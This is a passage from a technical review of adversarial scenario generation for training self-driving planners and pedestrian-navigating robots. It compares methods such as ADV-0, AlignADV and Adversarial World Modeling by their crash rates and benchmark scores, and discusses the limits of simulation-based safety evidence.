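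Temperature affects stability as well as realism. The best setting in ADV-0's tests was 0.1, and lower settings probably made the attacks too hard for the car early in training. Engineers could start with a high temperature and lower it as the car improves, so that the car faces the worst attacks only after it has learned to drive. A temperature of 5 was barely adversarial in the tests, which is odd if the scores are in metres of progress. At that temperature, a candidate that lowered the car's score by 30 points would still be about 400 times as likely to be chosen as a harmless one, so ADV-0 may rescale its scores before applying the temperature.

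### Hazards that no plan survives

Some attacks are useless for training however late they come. If the car crashes with the same penalty whatever it does, the gradient contains only noise. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) argues that such scenes make a driving policy overly conservative or cause training to collapse.

A policy is pushed towards caution by scenes where no plan does well but timid plans score best. A lack of signal can't do this by itself. Suppose a car earns one point per metre and loses ten for a collision. Crossing a junction normally earns it 40 points, and creeping up to the line and waiting earns 5. If an attacker rams the car ten metres into every crossing, no matter how it steers or brakes, crossing scores 10 − 10 = 0. Waiting still scores 5, so the car learns not to cross. With enough of these attacks in training, it may also wait at junctions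 where nobody is attacking.

Kedia and colleagues' relative payoff discourages the forecaster from creating hazards that the demonstrator's plan would also hit. But that plan is a recording and can't react, so it may hit a hazard that an alert driver could avoid. The payoff then doesn't reward the forecaster for including that hazard, although it would be good practice for the planner.

Mei and colleagues test instead whether anyone could have coped. Their system, AlignADV, looks for the scene that gives the current driving policy the lowest return, subject to

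max over all policies *π* of *J*(*π*, scene) ≥ *δ*,

where *J* is the expected return and *δ* is a minimum acceptable score. A solvable hazard is a scene that meets this condition, so at least one way of driving has to get through it acceptably.

Nobody can check every policy, so AlignADV uses a single rule-based expert that knows where the other vehicles will go and controls the car precisely. AlignADV runs the expert in the simulator against each candidate attack and counts the scene as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85 per cent of the route. The second requirement excludes the ambush at the junction, where the only way to avoid a crash is to give up on crossing.

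The researchers then retrain the attack generator by direct preference optimisation, before the car's own training begins. For each of the original traffic scenes, the generator proposes 32 trajectories for an attacking vehicle, and the researchers prefer trajectories the expert survives to those it doesn't. If the expert survives all 32, the scene adds no preference pairs. If it survives none, they prefer trajectories that let it get further along the route, provided the difference exceeds 2 per cent of the route.

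Retraining cut the number of unsolvable candidates from 606 to 20 and raised the share of solvable ones from 96.05 to 99.87 per cent. The attacks remained about as dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds both before and after. Before retraining, about 4 per cent of candidates were unsolvable, but an attacker that picks the most dangerous of 32 candidates could select an unsolvable one much more often than that.

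The expert's success or failure is an imperfect measure of solvability. The expert may fail only because its rules don't include the right manoeuvre, or succeed because it knows the future. In the corridor, an expert that knows which side the pedestrian will take passes safely every time, while a robot that has to commit before the pedestrian does can pass safely at most half the time. The fall from 606 to 20 was also measured with the same expert that supplied the training preferences, so it reflects how well the generator learned that expert's judgments. A different expert, or one that sees only what the car sees, would provide a more independent test.

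AlignADV also controls when the car meets each hazard. It generates no new attacks at the start of training, but the chance of generating one in each run rises steadily to 90 per cent by the halfway point and stays there. A separate network predicts the probability *p* that the current policy will get through a given scene, using the policy's responses to 149 standard traffic situations and to recent moments from that scene. Every 25,000 training steps, AlignADV updates these predictions and gives each scene a sampling weight of 1 − *p*, so the car practises most on the scenes it is likely to fail.

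This weighting makes the solvability filter more important. A scene that nobody can survive has a *p* close to zero, so it would receive nearly the largest possible weight for as long as it stayed in the library. Weighting scenes by *p*(1 − *p*) would be safer, because it favours scenes the car survives about half the time and gives little weight to hopeless or easy ones. But it would also give the car little practice on solvable hazards it had not yet begun to learn.

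Mei and colleagues report that AlignADV needed up to 40.6 per cent fewer training steps than baseline methods, while also reducing collisions and improving route completion. That figure is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from removing unsolvable hazards. It also excludes the preparatory work of running the expert on thousands of candidate attacks and collecting results from many partly trained driving policies.

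## Whether the trained planners are safer

A planner can do well in the game without becoming much safer on the road, so the strength of the evidence depends on the test. Tests against the adversary used in training give the weakest evidence, because a planner that learned anything would improve on them. Unfamiliar adversaries show whether it learned more than how to respond to one opponent. Ordinary scenes, which make up most driving, show how much the extra caution hurts routine performance. Recorded rare events give the strongest evidence, because they happened and no adversary designed them. Researchers have run all four kinds of test, but almost entirely in simulation.

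### Pedestrians who ignore the robot

Kedia and colleagues tested their planner in a crowd simulator and on recordings of real pedestrians. In the simulator, a robot heads for a goal among five people who walk towards their own goals and ignore it. The demonstrator, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, supplied 5,000 episodes, and the researchers kept half for testing. For the real recordings, they trained on four of five datasets and tested on the remaining one, with each pedestrian taking a turn as the "robot".

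Kedia and colleagues present collision costs and collision rates as charts without printed values, so only the direction of the results is clear. When the forecasts came from the adversary, the ordinary planner's costs rose sharply, and the game-trained planner did better. The game-trained planner also had lower costs when its plans were checked against what people actually did next, which tests it in ordinary scenes. The paper's text reports fewer collisions only for the simulator, and only when plans were checked against forecasts. Results on the real recordings had wider error ranges, which the researchers attribute to measurement noise and the variety of human behaviour.

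The game barely changed how closely the plans matched the recordings. On real pedestrians, the planner's average distance from the recorded path rose from 0.387 to 0.391 metres, a smaller rise than the forecaster's. In the simulator, the planner's average error rose from 0.184 to 0.193 metres, and its error at the end of the plan rose from 0.268 to 0.283 metres. The robot finished about as close to the demonstrator's position as before, which is some evidence that it hadn't frozen. But these plans last only two seconds, which is too short to show whether the robot gives way repeatedly.

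The safety gain is hard to attribute to the adversary because the collision cost entered training at the same time. In the general algorithm, the ordinary planner minimises expected cost, but in these experiments it learned only to imitate recorded motion. The lower costs could therefore come from the collision cost alone. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to train a planner with the same collision cost against the maximum-likelihood forecaster. A planner with a wider safety margin would also be a useful comparison, because a single adversarial path works much like an extra margin.

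The tests also do not include people who react to the robot. This matters little in the simulator, where people would have moved the same way whatever the robot did, so their recorded movements are a fair check on a new plan. Real pedestrians adjust to one another. If a planner sends one pedestrian to the left, a neighbour who would have stepped aside still follows the recorded path in the test, and the plan may look worse than it is. The plan may also look better than it is, if the change would have confused the neighbour. For future work, Kedia and colleagues suggest closed-loop tests with people who suddenly change their goals.

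### Unfamiliar attackers

The researchers behind ADV-0, whose attacker chooses another vehicle's path, ran a much larger comparison. They trained cars on 400 recorded traffic scenes and tested them on 100 others, using six reinforcement learning algorithms and five random seeds for each. Every car drove the test scenes in their ordinary form and then under four attackers: ADV-0's own, a simple heuristic one, SAGE (the generator that Nie and colleagues built), and CAT, an earlier method whose attacker seeks collisions. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* gives these average crash rates, in per cent:

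| Training | Ordinary scenes | ADV-0 attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks | Heuristic attacks | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 24.0 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 26.1 | 27.9 |
| Heuristic attacks | 20.1 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| Replayed recordings | 20.9 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 31.0 | 32.0 |

Cars trained with ADV-0 were safer even against attackers they hadn't trained against. Their crash rate was lower than that of cars trained on replayed recordings, by 8.5 percentage points under ADV-0's attacks and by an average of 8.9 points under the three unfamiliar attackers. They also crashed less under CAT's attacks than cars trained with CAT did. The mean crash rate fell by 4 to 11 points for all six algorithms, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular algorithm.

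The evidence for updating the attacker throughout training is less consistent across algorithms. Without those updates, the mean crash rate was 25.8 per cent, 1.8 points higher than with them. More than half of that difference came from TD3, whose crash rate fell from 31.4 to 25.5 per cent with the updates. The updates lowered the rate for the other five algorithms by between 0.2 and 1.8 points.

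"Unfamiliar" also has a narrow meaning here. Each attacker sends one road user along a fixed path, in the same simulator and in scenes from the same dataset. The attackers differ more in which path they choose than in the kind of hazard they create. A car that copes with all four attackers may still be unprepared for two vehicles that block it together, or for a child who runs out and then turns back.

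ADV-0 also improved two existing planners, PlanTF and SMART, which had learned to drive by imitating recordings. Averaged over the same five tests, PlanTF's crash rate fell from 35.7 to 26.3 per cent and SMART's from 39.6 to 30.5. The comparison has a similar gap to Kedia and colleagues', because fine-tuning added reinforcement learning and the attacker at once. The attacker may have contributed, since PlanTF's crash rate fell by 11 points under attack but only 2 points in ordinary scenes, and SMART showed much the same pattern. Fine-tuning the same planners on ordinary scenes alone would show whether it did.

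In *World Models as Adversaries*, the unfamiliar opponent was a held-out version of the system's own adversarial traffic model. The researchers ran seven planners in this traffic and scored them from 0 to 100 on a combination of safety, progress, comfort and rule-following. The planner trained with Adversarial World Modeling scored highest, at 74.53, compared with 71.71 for the reference planner it started from.

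Under attack, though, the trained planner scored 3.14 points lower than in ordinary traffic. This drop was smaller than the reference planner's 4.15 points but larger than those of the five unrelated planners, which lost 1.25 to 3.03 points despite never having trained against this kind of adversary. The adversary had learned its attacks against the reference planner, and the trained planner was designed to stay close to the reference, so the attacks probably still suited it.

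### Ordinary driving and the price of caution

A low collision rate is weak evidence of safety if the car barely drives. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), which studies how to move driving policies from simulators to real cars, switches partway through training from a perfect bird's-eye view of the scene to a degraded one. At that point, one policy's collision rate fell sharply, to between 0.31 and 0.48. The policy had also become far more conservative and was making much shorter trips, and the researchers attribute most of the apparent gain to this.

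ADV-0's results don't fit that explanation. In ordinary scenes, its cars crashed in 15.9 per cent of runs and completed 74.2 per cent of the route on average, while cars trained on replayed recordings crashed in 20.9 per cent of runs and completed 69.2 per cent of the route. If many of ADV-0's cars had begun to stall, average completion would have fallen. The extra distance could still come entirely from fewer crashes, since a crash ends the run.

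Mei and colleagues, whose AlignADV system filters out hazards that no plan survives, found the same pattern in 98 test scenes. They compared four ways of training:

| Training | Crashes, ordinary scenes (%) | Route completed, ordinary scenes (%) | Crashes under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | 18.65 | 73.69 | 40.31 |
| Unfiltered attacks | 15.95 | 75.73 | 35.77 |
| Solvable attacks only | 14.79 | 77.84 | 33.27 |
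| Solvable attacks, matched to the car's weaknesses | 11.80 | 79.30 | 31.37 |

Training on unfiltered attacks improved ordinary driving in Mei and colleagues' experiment, although they warn that unsolvable attacks make a car overly conservative. Filtering out the unsolvable attacks changed ordinary crashes by a further 1.16 points, which is less than the typical difference between training runs. Choosing scenes to match the car's weaknesses lowered ordinary crashes by another 3 points. Unsolvable attacks could still do more harm where they are more common.

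These cars also had much left to learn, since even the best crashed in more than a tenth of ordinary scenes. Some of those crashes are probably artefacts of the simulation, because the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and don't brake for a car that drives more slowly than the recorded driver did. In another of ADV-0's tests, a simple rule-based driver collided in 19 per cent of scenes without any attack.

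Training can help a competent planner less than a weak one, and can harm it more. The reference planner for Adversarial World Modeling already scored above 90 on randomly chosen scenes before training. Training raised that score by only 0.01 points when other traffic replayed its recorded movements and 0.67 points when other traffic reacted.

This depended on the part of training that anchors the planner to the reference planner in normal traffic. When the researchers removed it, the score with reactive traffic fell from 90.71 to 88.60, below the planner's score before adversarial training. The collision component fell by 1.68 points and the time-to-collision component by 3.35. The anchor therefore protected ordinary driving while barely affecting the score on hard scenes, which was 80.05 with it and 80.20 without it. A similar anchor would probably help anyone who applies adversarial training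 to a planner that already drives well.

Even with the anchor, the planner made less progress than the reference planner, scoring 83.60 against 87.93 on hard scenes with a learned model of normal traffic. It scored better on collisions, 93.38 against 89.15, and better overall. That seems a reasonable exchange, but the judgment depends on how the benchmark weights the two scores, and a passenger in a hurry might give progress more weight.

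The drawbacks of ADV-0's fine-tuning are less clear for PlanTF and SMART. The penalty for departing from a target speed of 10 metres per second grew by 19 per cent for PlanTF and 8 per cent for SMART, which the paper interprets as more conservative driving. But their chosen plans made 14 to 16 per cent more progress over the two seconds measured, so the planners may have varied their speed more instead of slowing down.

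### Rare events, recorded and constructed

To test cars on hazards that no attacker had designed, ADV-0 searched 500 further recorded segments for four kinds of dangerous or unusual moments: less than 0.4 seconds to a collision, two road users crossing the same spot within a second of each other, very hard braking or jerky motion, and unusual patterns of movement. It then rebuilt these scenes in the simulator and let each trained car drive. The reported shares imply roughly 37, 17, 16 and 26 scenes in the four categories. The averages count each category equally, so the smallest ones strongly affect the result.

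The main result is a near-miss rate, the share of runs in which the car came within half a metre or one second of a collision without having one. The table gives average rates in per cent:

| Training | Other traffic reacts | Other traffic replays its recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 63.5 | 61.0 |
| CAT | 83.0 | 75.4 |
| Heuristic attacks | 74.5 | 68.8 |
| Replayed recordings | 89.5 | 85.1 |

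The reduction is large, but a near miss that becomes a crash no longer counts, so a car could lower its near-miss rate by crashing more. The paper's table for these scenes has no crash rate to rule this out. For every kind of training, near misses were more common when other traffic could react, as one would expect if other drivers' braking turned some crashes into near misses.

Other measures make it unlikely that ADV-0's cars simply crashed more. With reactive traffic, their average shortest time to collision was 0.99 seconds, compared with 0.59 for cars trained on replayed recordings. The share of time in which only braking harder than 6 metres per second squared would have prevented a collision fell from 69.7 to 33.7 per cent. These results support the claim that adversarial training prepares a car for real hazards, and they are the most relevant evidence so far. They are weaker evidence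 than a road test would give, because the original hazard may not develop in the same way once the car departs from the recorded driver's path.

The long-tail test in *World Models as Adversaries* uses constructed hazards instead. Its researchers took ten recorded scenes and gave each one eight variations, all with at least one jaywalking pedestrian added. The table shows results on this set and on the established benchmarks, next to those of PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner:

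| Test set | Reference planner | After adversarial training | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard scenes, replayed traffic | 77.45 | 80.05 | 65.08 |
| Hard scenes, reactive traffic | 77.20 | 78.48 | 75.19 |
| Random scenes, replayed traffic | 91.23 | 91.24 | 90.05 |
| Random scenes, reactive traffic | 90.04 | 90.71 | 91.64 |
| InterPlan, full set | 56.64 | 58.74 | 69.64 |
| Long-tail set | 34.89 | 40.70 | 45.93 |

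InterPlan is an existing benchmark that adds obstacles, pedestrians and traffic to recorded scenes to force difficult interactions. The researchers built the long-tail set with InterPlan's tools but chose the scenes themselves. They left out scenes dominated by traffic cones or stopped objects and concentrated on ones where a planner has to yield and can recover. Their method is meant to correct failures in such scenes, so its gain of 2.10 points on the full InterPlan set is a better guide to its general value than its gain of 5.81 points on the long-tail set.

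The long-tail set is also less varied than its 80 scenes suggest. Three of its eight variations place a pedestrian close ahead on a straight road and differ only in how assertively the surrounding traffic behaves. The reference planner scored 33.30 on all three, so the difference apparently had no effect on it. These three variations also produced the largest gains, and counting them as one lowers the average gain from 5.8 to 4.9 points. Scores improved on seven of the eight variations and fell slightly on the other, a left turn in dense traffic.

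PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner with no adversarial training, scored 11 points higher than the adversarially trained planner on the full InterPlan set and 5 points higher on the long-tail set, but 15 points lower on hard scenes with replayed traffic. Adversarial training improved one learned planner, but for some hazards the choice of planner mattered more than the training. An engineer who cares mainly about jaywalkers might do better to start with the rule-based planner, or combine the two.

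### From simulation to the road

On the same benchmark, a simulated score can be a poor measure of safety. On hard scenes, the human driver's recorded path scores 85.96 when the other traffic replays its recorded movements. When the other traffic reacts, the path scores only 68.80, because the recording can't respond to what the others now do. The adversarially trained planner scores 78.48 in that setting, but this doesn't show that it drives better than the human did.

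Simulated traffic can make a planner look safer or less safe than it is. Replayed vehicles don't yield when real drivers would, while simple reactive models brake in regular ways that a planner can learn to exploit. Neither includes a driver who makes eye contact, waves the car through or grows impatient with its caution. The planners also get cleaner information than a real car would. ADV-0's cars got the positions of nearby objects from an idealised laser scanner, and the paper lists camera input as a remaining challenge. A planner that leaves half a metre for a cyclist may leave much less if its estimate of the cyclist's position is wrong.

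Test sets also contain far more hazards than roads do. If one real scene in a thousand resembles an ADV-0 attack, and training lowers the chance of a crash in such a scene by 8.5 percentage points, as it did in the simulator, then training would prevent about one crash in every 12,000 scenes overall. One extra crash in every 12,000 ordinary scenes would cancel that benefit, and a test on 100 ordinary scenes couldn't detect so small an increase. A loss as large as the one that appeared when the researchers removed Adversarial World Modeling's anchor would outweigh the benefit many times over.

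Liu and Feng identify the rarity of dangerous events as an obstacle to making cars safe, and it is just as much an obstacle to proving that they are safe. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a car crashes in fewer than one scene in a million would take about 3 million independent scenes without a crash. The ADV-0 researchers repeated the training with new random seeds, which shows how much results vary between runs but doesn't add to the variety of test scenes.

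A few studies have moved part of the test out of the simulator. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents SCENGE, which generates dangerous scenes for adversarial training. The researchers trained a car on eight routes in each of eight kinds of traffic situation and tested it on two other routes. Its collision rate fell by 3.1 per cent and its overall score rose by 94.7 per cent, so avoided collisions probably account for little of the improvement. They then gave the original and retrained models sequences of real camera images containing possible dangers, such as a pedestrian standing by the road, and concluded that the improvement carried over. This tests whether the model recognises danger in real images, but not what happens after the car reacts, because the next image is the same whether the car brakes or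 not.

University of Michigan Engineering (2026) reports that a vehicle's safety performance on the university's Mcity test track improved by 90 per cent after training on simulated data that combined near misses with failures. This is the closest thing to a road test, and it shows that simulated practice with rare dangers can improve a physical car. But the result concerns the mix of incidents in the training data, so it supports zero-sum training only indirectly.

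Track tests also have limits. Earlier ones at Mcity used augmented reality, in which a real car drives among virtual vehicles. This makes it safe to stage a near collision and tests the car's real steering and brakes, but the other drivers are still software. Researchers could find out whether the game itself helps by putting two versions of the same planner on such a track, one trained with the adversary and one trained the same amount without it, and comparing their collisions and progress. Kedia and colleagues' robot would be cheaper to test, since it could move slowly among volunteers who are free to step aside, hesitate or change direction.
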